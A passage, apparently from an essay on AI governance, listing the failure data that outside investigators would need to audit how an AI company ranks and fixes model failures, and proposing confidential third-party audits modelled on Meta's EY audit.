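The first section listed what an investigator would need to test for skew, including the dates on which a company found and fixed each failure. To check the ranking as well, outsiders would need some further details of every failure, fixed or not:

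- the definition, the sample size, the interval around the rate, and the grader's known errors
- the severity weight, who chose it, and the weights at which the ranking would change
- how far the failure actually spread and how much staff time the fix actually took
- the rate after the fix, including rates for small groups and any increase in needless refusals

The company should also state how much staff time it reserves for failures that it can't measure.

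The company could release counts at once but hold back technical details until the failure is fixed, because publishing a working jailbreak earlier would help attackers. Conversations about suicide should stay private. An outside auditor could examine a random sample of conversations under a confidentiality agreement, recalculate the rates and look for failures missing from the list. Meta hired the accounting firm EY to audit its enforcement figures, including prevalence, and published the result in 2022. An audit of an AI company would also need to cover the dates and the staff time, because accurate failure rates alone can't show what the company chose to fix first.
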